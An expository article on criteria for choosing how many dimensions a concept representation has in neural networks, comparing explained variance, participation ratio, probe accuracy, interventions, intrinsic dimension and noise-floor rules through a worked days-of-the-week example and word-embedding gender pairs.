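# Criteria for choosing how many dimensions a concept representation has

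## What it means for a concept to have a number of dimensions

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, each of which is a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers often find that a human concept, such as the sentiment of a review, corresponds to one part of this space. In the simplest case, that part is a single direction, and the further a point lies along it, the more positive the review. Other concepts seem to need a plane, or a flat space with five or fifty dimensions, so the researcher has to choose a number. There is no standard method for choosing it. Researchers use several criteria, which rely on different measurements and can give different numbers for the same concept.

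Asking how many dimensions a concept has presupposes what *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the linear subspace hypothesis and credits to Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. It holds that all the information about a concept such as verbal number (singular or plural) lies in one flat part, or subspace, of a language model's representation space. Without something like this hypothesis, there is no subspace whose dimensions can be counted, though it may well be false for some concepts.

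### Activations and contrast differences

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it has a vector of numbers called the activation. The length of that vector, *d*, is fixed for a given model. It is 896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses as its running example, and in the thousands in larger models. Some researchers take the activation at the last token of a text, while others average over all the tokens of the prompt, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) does. Each choice gives a different set of vectors, so any count of a concept's dimensions is specific to a layer, a position and a dataset.

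A single activation mixes the concept with everything else about the text. To isolate the concept, researchers build pairs of texts. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) uses datasets in which both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour of interest and the other ends with the opposite letter. Subtracting the second text's activation from the first's gives a contrast difference. Stacking the differences from *n* pairs as rows gives a matrix *H* with *n* rows and *d* columns. Most of the variance-based counts start from this matrix.

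Subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share but keeps any systematic difference, even if it is unrelated to the concept, so it matters a great deal how well the pairs match. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) build one matrix from harmful and harmless prompts, which differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them. They build another from refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless question, so the subject cancels.

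Nuisance variation is variation unrelated to the concept. Xenos and colleagues measured its effect on ten concepts from a steering benchmark, using a training set in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one cluster of topics. A direction computed from differences between class means had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 would mean that the two point the same way. Its benchmark score was 46 percent lower than with a training set that had a natural mix of topics.

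The simplest approach is to average the rows of *H*, which gives one direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists this among the most common methods, along with taking the first principal component of the differences. Im and Li proved that adding the average to the activations without the concept brings them closer, in mean squared distance, to their partners with the concept than adding any other single vector would. Whether one vector is enough depends on how the rows scatter around that average.

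### Subspaces, rank and projection

A subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by adding multiples of a few basis vectors. One basis vector gives a line through the origin, and two independent ones give a plane. The number of independent basis vectors is the subspace's rank, *k*. A concept subspace is a subspace that someone proposes as representing a concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) point out in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* that any subspace meets this definition, so criteria are needed for what makes one good.

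Projection splits an activation into the part inside the subspace and the part perpendicular to it. If the columns of a matrix *U* are *k* perpendicular basis vectors of length one, the projection matrix is $P = UU^\top$. The part of an activation *h* inside the subspace is *Ph*, and the remainder is $(I-P)h$, where *I* is the identity matrix. For example, if the subspace is the floor of a room, the point (3, 4, 5) splits into (3, 4, 0) on the floor and (0, 0, 5) pointing straight up. Projecting a second time changes nothing, which is the defining property of a projection, $P^2 = P$.

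The rank of a matrix of real activations, meaning the number of its rows that are independent of each other, can't be used as *k* because it counts noise. Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations over many texts for each of 275 personas, such as a pirate or an accountant, and subtracts the overall mean. The resulting 275 vectors span 274 dimensions (one is lost because centred vectors sum to zero). This doesn't show that persona is a 274-dimensional concept, because each average retains a little noise in its own direction, and the rank counts every such direction as fully as the largest one.

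Another shortcut is to count labels. Guerner and colleagues set *k* to one less than the number of values the concept can take, so the distinction between singular and plural gets one dimension. This is a reasonable default for a concept with a short, fixed list of values, but it gives little guidance for a concept like refusal, where the yes-or-no label may cover several kinds of behaviour.

### Principal components and two ways to summarise them

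If points on a sheet of paper form the shape of a tilted cigar, they spread out most along its length, and this direction is the first principal component. The second runs across the width, at right angles to the first. The variance of the points along each component is an eigenvalue, λ, of their covariance matrix. In *d* dimensions, each new component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, explain that this is a natural way to build a subspace because, among all flat *k*-dimensional spaces through the centre of the cloud, the one through the first *k* components is closest to the points in squared distance.

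Explained variance is the share of the total that the first *k* components hold:

$$\mathrm{EV}(k) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

If the cigar has variance 9 along its length and 1 across its width, then EV(1) is 0.9. To get a rank out of this formula, a researcher has to choose a threshold. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}$$

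The participation ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, for the cigar-shaped cloud and 2 for a round cloud with variance 5 in both directions. Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. The first two components hold 78.8 and 16.7 percent of the variance, so a 95 percent threshold gives two dimensions, while the participation ratio is roughly 1.5.

The participation ratio is attractive because it is a soft count. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, note that *D* equal eigenvalues give a ratio of exactly *D*, and that adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the matrix rank to *D* + 1. Rank and effective dimensionality can differ widely. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes a channel between two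 groups of neurons that formally has ten dimensions but has an effective dimensionality close to two.

Small samples make the naive estimate of the ratio too low. Under some regularity assumptions, Chun and colleagues derive that the reciprocal of this estimate is about 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/γ, where *P* is the number of inputs, *Q* the number of neurons and γ the true value. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and a true value of 50, the naive estimate is about 32.

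Centring is a particular problem for contrast differences. Principal component analysis first subtracts the mean row, which here is the average difference, the direction that most one-dimensional methods use. Im and Li describe the extreme case, in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The centred rows are then all zero and no first component exists, although one vector describes the concept perfectly. A singular value decomposition of the uncentred matrix is much the same analysis without the subtraction, and it would find one dimension. Wang and colleagues run it alongside the centred analysis. Two researchers with identical data can therefore get dimension counts that differ by one, depending on whether they centre the data.

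Researchers can also avoid choosing *k* by using a conceptor, an operator that multiplies each component by λ/(λ + *c*), where *c* is a noise level. Components with large λ are almost unchanged, and the smaller λ is, the more the component shrinks. Researchers then don't have to justify keeping the tenth component and dropping the eleventh, but they still have to set *c*.

### Probes and interventions

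Researchers can't tell from variance whether a direction has anything to do with the concept, so they test this with a probe, a classifier (usually linear) trained to predict the concept label from activations. Naowarat and colleagues train one probe on the part of the activations inside the subspace and another on the remainder. They call the first probe's accuracy retention and the second's leakage. Both can be high, because a model can hold the same information in more than one place, and this weakens any claim to have found the only subspace for the concept.

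A probe can also succeed on information that the model never uses. To find out what the model uses, researchers change an activation during a run and see how the output changes.

Ablation replaces the activation *h* with $(I-P)h$, which removes the part of *h* that lies in the subspace. Additive steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a vector in the subspace and α is the steering strength. Wang and colleagues treat the two as complementary, because addition tests whether the directions are enough to produce a behaviour and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on them.

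An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the base activation's component in the subspace with the source's. Tanyel and Ayvaz write the result as $h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$, with *P* as above. In an example from *pyvene* (2024), which describes a software library for such experiments, the base is "The capital of Spain is" and the source is "The capital of Italy is". If the swapped component represented the country, we would expect the model to answer "Rome". That example swaps a few individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines the intervention for any subspace by rotating the space before the swap.

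### Four questions about the same concept

Explained variance, the participation ratio and the scree plot (the eigenvalues drawn in falling order) all describe how the data's variance is spread across directions. By these criteria, a direction counts as a dimension if enough variance lies along it, ideally more than the noise floor, the level that noise alone would reach.

Another criterion, held-out probe accuracy, depends on which directions a classifier can use to predict the label. The researcher raises *k* until accuracy on unseen texts stops improving by more than some tolerance. A direction with little variance still counts as a full dimension if it separates the classes.

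Researchers use interventions to test which directions change the model's behaviour. They enlarge the subspace until adding more dimensions no longer changes the effect of steering, ablation or interchange, a point known as saturation.

Finally, the intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie. A thread coiled like a spring extends in three dimensions, but the distance along the thread is enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is one. The usual estimators calculate intrinsic dimension from the distances between nearest neighbours. Chun and colleagues call it local dimensionality, to distinguish it from the global dimensionality calculated from eigenvalues.

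### When k is too small or too large

Guerner and colleagues set out four properties of an ideal concept subspace. The subspace should hold all the information about the concept (encapsulation), and the rest of the space should hold none of it (erasure). A subspace with too few dimensions fails both. The rest of the space should also keep all the unrelated information (stability), and the subspace should contain nothing beyond the concept (containment). A subspace with too many dimensions may fail these two.

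When *k* is too small, an ablation removes only part of the concept, and the model can still use the rest. A researcher who sees no change in behaviour might then wrongly conclude that the model never relied on the concept. Steering is also limited, because a vector from the subspace can produce only the forms of the behaviour that the subspace covers.

When *k* is too large, the dimensions also capture unrelated content. Transplanting all 274 dimensions of the persona vectors from one text into another would transfer the pirate persona, but also much of the topic, the message length and perhaps the language. In a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues found that a larger subspace for speaker identity captured the speaker better, but also captured more information about which speech sounds were being spoken.

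Extra dimensions can weaken the signal a researcher wants. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), a single direction in the later layers separates literal from figurative uses of nouns with an AUROC of around 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). From the middle layers onward, the score fell as the subspace grew. A classifier with unlimited data could ignore useless dimensions, so such a drop probably reflects the scoring method or the sample size as much as the model.

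Leakage can occur even when *k* is large enough, which makes the two errors hard to tell apart. Guerner and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example in which the vertical axis encodes whether a verb is singular or plural, and the horizontal axis encodes which verb it is. In their imaginary corpus, *walk* occurs only in the plural and *go* only in the singular. Removing the vertical axis correctly removes the encoding of grammatical number, but number remains perfectly predictable from the horizontal axis. Eliminating this leakage would require raising *k* from one to two, which would also erase the verb's identity.

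## A constructed concept with a known answer, measured by every criterion

Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions a concept has in a real language model, so researchers can't check which criterion came closest. The designer of an invented model chooses that number. The model below represents the days of the week in two dimensions, and its design is enough to calculate what each criterion would return. It imitates the circular representations of the days that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) identified in real models.

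### The design

Each activation has 100 coordinates. The seven days sit at equal steps of 51.43 degrees around a circle of radius 2, which lies in the plane of the first two coordinates. The third coordinate holds a nuisance quantity, say the length of the text, with variance 16. Every coordinate also carries independent noise with variance 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1. If θ is the angle of the day, *t* the nuisance and ε the noise, the activation is

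$$h = (2\cos\theta,\; 2\sin\theta,\; t,\; 0, \dots, 0) + \varepsilon$$

The model computes an angle from the first two coordinates and names the nearest day. Nothing else affects its answer, and a single line in the plane of those coordinates isn't enough to determine the angle, so the true rank is 2. Counting labels, as Guerner and colleagues do, would wrongly give 6.

### Explained variance in the raw activations

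Every day lies at distance 2 from the centre, so the squares of its two coordinates sum to 4. Because the seven days are evenly spaced, this total splits equally between the two axes of the plane on average, giving a variance of 2 along each. With the noise added, the eigenvalues are 16.01 for the nuisance, 2.01 for each of the two directions in the plane, and 0.01 for each of the other 97 directions. They sum to 16.01 + 4.02 + 0.97 = 21.

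The first principal component holds 16.01/21, or 76.2 percent, of the variance and is unrelated to the day. Adding one direction of the plane brings the share to 85.8 percent, and adding the other brings it to 95.4 percent. Reaching 99 percent requires a variance of 20.79, which is 0.76 more than the first three components hold. Each further component adds only 0.01, so this takes 76 more components. A 75 percent rule gives *k* = 1, a 90 percent rule gives 3, and a 99 percent rule gives 79.

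An 80 percent rule gives the correct number of dimensions, 2, but the wrong subspace, because it keeps the nuisance component and only one line in the plane. Since the plane's two eigenvalues are equal, chance variation in the sample determines which line it keeps. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* gives 70 to 95 percent as the usual range of thresholds. In this example, thresholds in that range can give 1, 2 or 3 dimensions.

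The scree plot is ambiguous too. The eigenvalues drop from 16.01 to 2.01 after the first component and from 2.01 to 0.01 after the third. The first drop looks much larger on a linear axis (14 against 2), but the second looks larger on a logarithmic axis because it is a factor of 201 rather than 8. A reader might therefore pick one component or three, depending on the axis.

The nuisance also dominates the participation ratio:

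$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{21^2}{16.01^2 + 2 \times 2.01^2 + 97 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{441}{264.41} \approx 1.67$$

A nuisance this large is plausible. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) studied prompts that state a time and a day, and found mostly clock time in the first component and the circle of days in the second and third.

### Explained variance in matched differences

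Suppose the researcher writes pairs of texts with the same value of *t*, draws the day of each text independently, and subtracts one activation from the other. The nuisance cancels because both texts share *t*. The variances of independent quantities add, so the days contribute 4 along each axis of the plane, and the noise contributes 0.02 in each of the 100 coordinates. The eigenvalues are 4.02 twice and 0.02 ninety-eight times, and they sum to 8.04 + 1.96 = 10. Centring makes no difference because the average difference is zero.

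The scree plot now gives the right answer, two dimensions. The eigenvalues fall from 4.02 to 0.02 after the second component and then stay flat. In a finite sample the flat part would tilt slightly, but with 1,000 pairs the noise floor is about 0.035, less than a hundredth of the second eigenvalue. The first two components span exactly the plane that the model uses.

Percentage thresholds do worse than before. The first two components hold 80.4 percent of the variance. Reaching 90 percent takes another 0.96 units of variance, or 48 noise directions at 0.02 each, so a 90 percent rule selects 50 dimensions.

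| Threshold | *k* from raw activations | *k* from matched differences |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 50 |
| 95% | 3 | 75 |
| 99% | 79 | 95 |

The cleaner data give a worse count because removing the nuisance raises the noise's share of the total variance. The days still have four times the variance of the noise in both datasets (4 against 1, then 8 against 2). In the raw activations, the nuisance made the total so large that the noise was less than 5 percent of it, and a 90 percent rule could leave the noise out. Without the nuisance, the noise is 20 percent of the total, so any threshold above 80.4 percent includes some of it.

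*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses a threshold this high. Its 98 percent rule gives ranks between 68 and 74 as the number of examples in the prompt varies, and the paper warns that the figure depends on the threshold. The narrow range is some evidence that the estimate is repeatable. It doesn't show how many of the dimensions belong to the concept, because a 98 percent rule applied to the matched differences would give about 90 dimensions in every large sample, and 88 of them would be noise.

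The participation ratio also overshoots this time:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4.02^2 + 98 \times 0.02^2} = \frac{100}{32.36} \approx 3.09$$

Without noise, the participation ratio would be exactly 2. Together, the 98 noise eigenvalues add 1.96 to the sum in the numerator and only 0.04 to the denominator. Chun and colleagues describe the participation ratio as a lower bound on rank. This remains true here, but the bound is on the rank of the whole covariance matrix, which is 100, and not on the concept's two dimensions.

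### Probe accuracy

A probe can ignore the nuisance, however large its variance, because text length doesn't help predict the day. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) looks for the smallest subspace in which a probe's accuracy is within a fixed tolerance of what it can reach on the full activations. Here that full accuracy is practically 100 percent, so the number of dimensions depends on how accurate a probe can be with only one.

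It does surprisingly well on the right line. A line that points straight at one of the days is a poor choice, because the other six days then land on it in three coinciding pairs. A probe could identify the first day and guess within each pair, for an accuracy of 4/7, or 57 percent. Turning the line by a quarter of a step, 12.86 degrees, separates the pairs as far as possible. If Monday is the day 12.86 degrees from the line and the rest follow in order around the circle, the days have these coordinates:

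| Day | Position along the line | Height above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.950 | 0.445 |
| Tuesday | 0.868 | 1.802 |
| Wednesday | −0.868 | 1.802 |
| Thursday | −1.950 | 0.445 |
| Friday | −1.564 | −1.247 |
| Saturday | 0 | −2 |
| Sunday | 1.564 | −1.247 |

All seven days have different positions on the line, so a probe can separate them with cuts halfway between neighbours. The narrowest gaps are at the ends, between Monday and Sunday and between Thursday and Friday. Each is 0.386 wide, so the cut is 0.193 from the day on either side, or 1.93 standard deviations of the noise. Normally distributed noise exceeds that distance in a given direction about 2.7 percent of the time. Four of the seven days border one of these gaps, and the other gaps are wide enough to add almost no error. The average error is therefore about 4 × 2.7/7, or 1.5 percent, which makes the one-dimensional probe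 about 98.5 percent accurate.

With both dimensions, neighbouring days are 1.736 apart and the boundary between them is 8.7 standard deviations from either, so errors almost never happen. The second dimension adds 1.5 points of accuracy. A researcher would therefore report one dimension with a tolerance of 5 points, the value Hernandez and Andreas chose, but two with a tolerance of 1 point.

The noise level matters as much as the tolerance. If its standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.1, accuracy on the same line would fall to about 87 percent, while accuracy in the plane would stay close to 100. The 5-point tolerance would then give 2 dimensions, even though the circle and the way the model uses it would be the same.

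A researcher might also train probes on the leading principal components of the raw activations instead of searching for the best line. The first component holds only text length, so the probe would be at chance, 1/7. Adding the second would bring in one line of the plane, and accuracy would be between 57 and 98.5 percent, depending on which line it was. The probe would reliably get every day right only after the third component was added. With a strict tolerance, this procedure gives 3, because it counts the text-length component, which is unrelated to the concept but comes first in the ordering.

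### Interchange and ablation

An interchange intervention along the same line replaces the base activation's position along the line with the source's and keeps the base's height. It succeeds if the model then answers with the source's day. There are 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs of different days, and if we ignore the noise, the coordinates above determine the result for each pair.

With Saturday, at (0, −2), as the base and Sunday as the source, the swap moves the activation to (1.564, −2). Its angle is 13 degrees from Sunday's and 38 from Saturday's, so the model answers "Sunday" and the intervention succeeds. With Tuesday as the source, the activation moves to (0.868, −2), which is closest in angle to Saturday. The model therefore still answers "Saturday", even though the probe could tell Saturday and Tuesday apart on this line almost without error.

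This is because a swap along the line can't move an activation across it. Monday to Thursday lie above the line, and Friday to Sunday lie below it. All six swaps among the three days below work. Among the four above, only the swaps between Monday and Thursday and between Tuesday and Wednesday work, in both directions, because these pairs have equal heights. Every swap from one side to the other fails, so 10 of the 42 swaps succeed, or 24 percent. Swapping the whole plane transfers both coordinates and succeeds in all 42 cases, so interchange saturates at 2 dimensions. The improvement from 1 dimension to 2 is larger than any reasonable tolerance.

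The best line for a probe differs from the best line for interchange. On a line that points at one of the days, 14 swaps clearly succeed, but a probe confined to that line is right only 57 percent of the time. A researcher who uses a probe's direction for interventions may therefore be testing a poor candidate.

Ablating the 12.86-degree line sets each activation's position along it to zero and leaves its height unchanged. Friday, Saturday and Sunday end up straight below the centre, at Saturday's angle, so the model identifies only Saturday correctly. The other four days end up straight above the centre, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, and however the model breaks the tie, it gets one of the four right on average. Its accuracy drops from 100 percent to 2/7, about 29 percent. Ablating the whole plane leaves no angle to read, so accuracy drops to chance, which is 1/7, or about 14 percent.

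Ablating the first dimension thus causes five sixths of the accuracy loss that ablation can cause. A plot of accuracy against *k* would show a steep fall and then a small one, and a researcher could easily conclude that one dimension was nearly enough. The angle depends on both coordinates, so losing either one makes most of the model's answers wrong, but setting a new day requires control of both.

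Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about real models in *The Confidence Manifold*. For a concept with two values, erasing a single direction can reduce a linear probe's accuracy to chance, so a successful erasure is equally compatible with a one-dimensional mechanism and an eight-dimensional one. Of their causal methods, they rely only on interchange, repeated for a range of *k*, to bound the rank.

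Additive steering can mislead in a similar way. Adding a large enough multiple of the line's direction makes the model answer "Monday" whatever the original day was, and subtracting a large enough multiple makes it answer "Thursday". One dimension is enough if the experiment only tests whether steering can produce "Monday", but steering from any starting day to any of the seven days takes the whole plane.

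### Intrinsic dimension

Seven separate points have an intrinsic dimension of 0, so estimating it is only informative for a continuous version of the concept. If the concept is instead the time of the week, which moves around the circle, and text length is fixed, the angle alone determines each point's position. The intrinsic dimension is then 1, while the rank is still 2. If text length varied, the noise-free activations would form a cylinder, with an intrinsic dimension of 2. A researcher might mistake this for confirmation of the concept's true rank, but the two dimensions are the angle and text length.

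Noise makes even the 1 hard to recover. The difference between two activations for the same moment of the week has a variance of only 0.02 in each coordinate. Over 100 coordinates, however, the squared distance between them averages 2, so the typical distance is the square root of 2, or about 1.4, which is 70 percent of the circle's radius.

Nearest-neighbour estimators infer the dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. On a noise-free curve, a radius 36 percent larger contains about 36 percent more neighbours. In the noisy data, with 1,000 points around the circle, a typical point has no neighbour within 1.1 and dozens within 1.5, which is 36 percent further. Points scattered through a space of many dimensions show the same sharp increase. Position on the circle barely affects which points are nearest, since moving half a unit along it raises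 the typical distance only from 1.41 to 1.50. The estimators therefore measure mostly the noise, which fills all 100 dimensions.

Calibration tests show the same effect. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) placed 500 points on shapes of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space and added noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN, an estimator that uses each point's two nearest neighbours, returned 18.7 for a one-dimensional shape. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a six-dimensional sphere in 11 dimensions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in this example, raised the TwoNN estimate from 5.85 to 10.23.

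For the circle of days, the estimate would probably still fall well below 100. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that TwoNN and another common estimator give values that are too low when the true dimension is high, and that the shortfall grows with the dimension. The estimate would therefore lie somewhere between the circle's dimension, 1, and the noise's, 100, without measuring either.

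*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TwoNN, proposes a remedy. It thins out the data at random, which pushes the remaining neighbours further apart, and looks for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. For a plane with faint noise in 20 other directions, the estimate stayed constant at the correct value of 2 over such a range.

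The remedy needs neighbour distances that are large compared with the noise and small compared with the bends in the surface. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that small neighbourhoods tend to give overestimates when there is noise, and that large ones are more vulnerable to curvature. In this example the distances would have to be well above 1.4 yet well below the radius of 2, a range too narrow for a plateau. Averaging 100 activations for each moment of the week would cut the noise distance by a factor of ten, to 0.14. Neighbours half a unit apart would then be far enough apart to stand out from the noise, and close enough for the circle between them to be nearly straight.

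## Scree plots and explained variance for gender word pairs and recalled facts

Researchers used explained variance to count a concept's dimensions before large language models existed. A well-known early example used word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional embedding that the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News articles. To remove gender stereotypes from it, such as the link between *receptionist* and *female*, they needed to know which part of the space encoded gender.

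### Ten word pairs and one direction

They chose ten pairs of words, including *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair and scaled every difference to length one. The ten differences were not parallel, though they would be if gender were a single clean direction. This is partly because words have other meanings (*man* is also an exclamation and a verb) and partly because word counts in any finite corpus are noisy. Even so, one principal component explained more than half of the variance, far more than any other.

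In any set of ten vectors, some component explains the most variance, so Bolukbasi and colleagues compared this result with chance. They drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, computed each component's share of the variance, and averaged the shares over 1,000 draws. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each component explains close to a tenth of the variance, from roughly 13 percent down to 7. The shares for the gender pairs fall much more steeply after the first component. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore hypothesised that this component captures gender, though they wrote their algorithms for subspaces with any number of dimensions.

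The largest component can hold more than half of the variance even when the pairs differ a good deal. If every two of the ten differences had the same cosine *c*, the largest component would hold (1 + 9*c*)/10 of the variance. It would reach half at a cosine of only 0.44, an angle of about 64 degrees. The rest of the variance could be noise or a second dimension of gender, and ten pairs are too few to tell.

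Separate evidence indicates that the differences encode gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowdworkers for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions. Sorting these words by whether they lie closer to *she* or to *he* agreed with the crowd 92 percent of the time. Sorting them by *Mary* and *John* agreed only 75 percent of the time, so the pairs vary in how much they capture besides gender.

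The comparison with random vectors is a weak test. If the words of an embedding spread out more in some directions than in others, the differences between arbitrary pairs of words would also have a dominant component. Those differences would have made a stricter comparison.

The debiasing algorithm subtracts each pair's own midpoint and leaves the average difference in place, which amounts to an uncentred analysis of the differences. This is sensible because the order of the words within a pair is arbitrary, and an uncentred analysis gives the same result whether a researcher computes *she* minus *he* or *he* minus *she*. In a centred analysis, reversing one pair changes the average and therefore the components.

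### Stopping rules and the noise floor

A fixed-share rule keeps components up to a chosen percentage of the variance, but it does not account for noise. The elbow rule stops where a scree plot flattens, so it works only when there is an obvious gap.

Parallel analysis, introduced by the psychologist John Horn, uses a simulation instead. The researcher generates random noise with as many rows and columns as the real data, computes its eigenvalues, and repeats this many times. The first component's eigenvalue has to exceed the average largest eigenvalue of the noise (or, more strictly, its 95th percentile), the second has to exceed the average second-largest, and so on. The researcher keeps only the components before the first one that fails. Bolukbasi and colleagues' random draws are an informal version of this test.

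For large datasets, a formula can replace the simulation. If *n* rows of independent noise have variance σ² in each of *d* dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the noise is close to

$$\lambda_+ = \sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

The Marchenko–Pastur distribution describes how the eigenvalues of pure noise spread out. A researcher can use its upper edge as the noise floor and keep every component whose eigenvalue is above it.

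Matan Gavish and David Donoho derived a higher cutoff for a different purpose, reconstructing the noise-free data as accurately as possible. The direction of a component just above the noise floor is poorly estimated, so including the component adds more error than it removes. Their cutoff is the point where the error added equals the error removed.

Suppose a researcher has 200 contrast differences in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3-8B, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The ratio *d*/*n* is 20.48, so the largest noise eigenvalue is about (1 + √20.48)², or 30.5, even though no direction has a true variance above 1. Because 200 points span at most 200 dimensions, the total variance of about 4,096 is divided among 200 components, which average about 20.5 each.

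A fixed-share rule set at 90 percent must keep enough components to account for 3,686 units of variance. Each component holds at most 30.5 units, so the rule keeps at least 121 components of pure noise. The actual number is about 170 because most of these hold less than the maximum.

A real direction rises above the floor only if its true variance is more than $1 + \sqrt{d/n}$ times the noise variance, which is about 5.5 times here. In an uncentred analysis, a constant shift also counts towards this variance. If every pair differs by the same vector, that vector is detectable once it is about 2.1 noise standard deviations long, although the noise in a single difference has a length of about 64 in the same units.

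Now suppose the data contain four real directions, with true variances of 100, 40, 10 and 4. *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection* (Chandak and Yun, 2026) starts from formulas for such data that give the eigenvalue each direction produces in the sample and the angle between the estimated direction and the true one.

| True variance | Eigenvalue in the sample | Angle from the true direction |
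|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120.7 | 25° |
| 40 | 61.0 | 36° |
| 10 | 32.8 | 61° |
| 4 | hidden in the noise | about 90° |

The noise floor gives three dimensions. The Gavish–Donoho cutoff, an eigenvalue of 46.4, gives two. Someone reading the scree plot would probably also say two, since the third eigenvalue, 32.8, is barely larger than the largest noise eigenvalue, which is just above 30. The 90 percent rule gives about 170, almost the same as when there were no real directions.

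None of these rules finds the fourth direction, and no rule based on the eigenvalues could do so reliably without more data. A variance of 4 would rise above the noise floor only with more than 455 pairs. The noise floor does count the third direction, but the estimated direction is 61 degrees from the true one, so ablating it would miss most of the true direction.

### Agreement between two halves of the sample

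Scree plots can be useless when there are many more features than samples. Chandak and Yun simulated 100 samples with 1,000 features and 15 true dimensions, and the eigenvalues fell so smoothly that there was no visible elbow.

Their alternative is to look for directions that recur. They split the sample at random into two halves. The leading *D* components of one half (20 in this simulation) serve as a reference, and the leading *k* components of the other half are the candidate subspace. A real direction should appear in both halves, whereas noise directions from separate halves are nearly perpendicular to each other. One of their two criteria, the squared chordal distance between the subspaces, is

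$$D + k - 2\,(q_1 + \dots + q_k)$$

where *q* is the squared length of a candidate direction's projection onto the reference subspace. Every added direction costs 1 and earns back 2*q*, so it reduces the distance only if *q* is above one half. The chosen rank is the *k* with the smallest distance. In the simulation, this criterion gave 12. The other criterion, the Bures–Wasserstein distance, gives more credit for partial agreement, and it gave 14.

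Both numbers are below 15, and the theory explains why. Chandak and Yun construct a case with as many features as samples and five real directions, whose variances are 6, 4, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.7 times the noise. Four of the five are detectable, but the estimate of the fourth is so misaligned that including it moves the estimated subspace further from the true one. The best rank is three by the Bures–Wasserstein distance and two by the chordal distance. A researcher could defend two, three, four or five dimensions for the same data, depending on whether the aim is to approximate the subspace or count its directions.

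Splitting also raises the detection threshold, because each half has only half the data. The threshold becomes $1 + \sqrt{2d/n}$, which is 7.4 instead of 5.5 in the example with 200 differences. Chandak and Yun proved that an even split keeps this increase as small as possible.

In further simulations, they reduced the penalty for each dimension by an amount calibrated on pure noise, and compared the method with three others. One fits the Marchenko–Pastur distribution to the bulk of the eigenvalues, another is the Gavish–Donoho threshold, and the third is a version of parallel analysis that updates the noise floor after removing each component. The table shows the average number of dimensions each method selected over 1,000 runs, with 1,000 samples and 1,000 features.

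| Data | True number | Split halves (Bures–Wasserstein) | Noise-floor fit | Gavish–Donoho | Parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong directions, normal noise | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Strong directions, rare entries 20 times larger | 4 | 4.04 | 9.73 | 4.56 | 4.08 |
| Weak directions, normal noise | 4 | 4.03 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 4.18 |
| No directions, rare entries 30 times larger | 0 | 0.21 | 17.79 | 6.57 | 0.07 |

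With normally distributed noise, fitting the noise floor works perfectly for both strong and weak directions. The Gavish–Donoho threshold misses the weak ones by design, because it requires a variance of 4 and the strongest of them has 3.6. The rare large entries affect only about one number in 10,000, but they make the noise-floor fit give an estimate of almost 18 dimensions in data that contain none. Interpretability researchers should worry most about this row, because language model activations also have extreme values.

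Checking that a direction recurs in both halves of the data guards against sampling accidents, but not against a confound present throughout the dataset. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, they are longer in both halves, so the direction for length will recur as reliably as the direction for harm.

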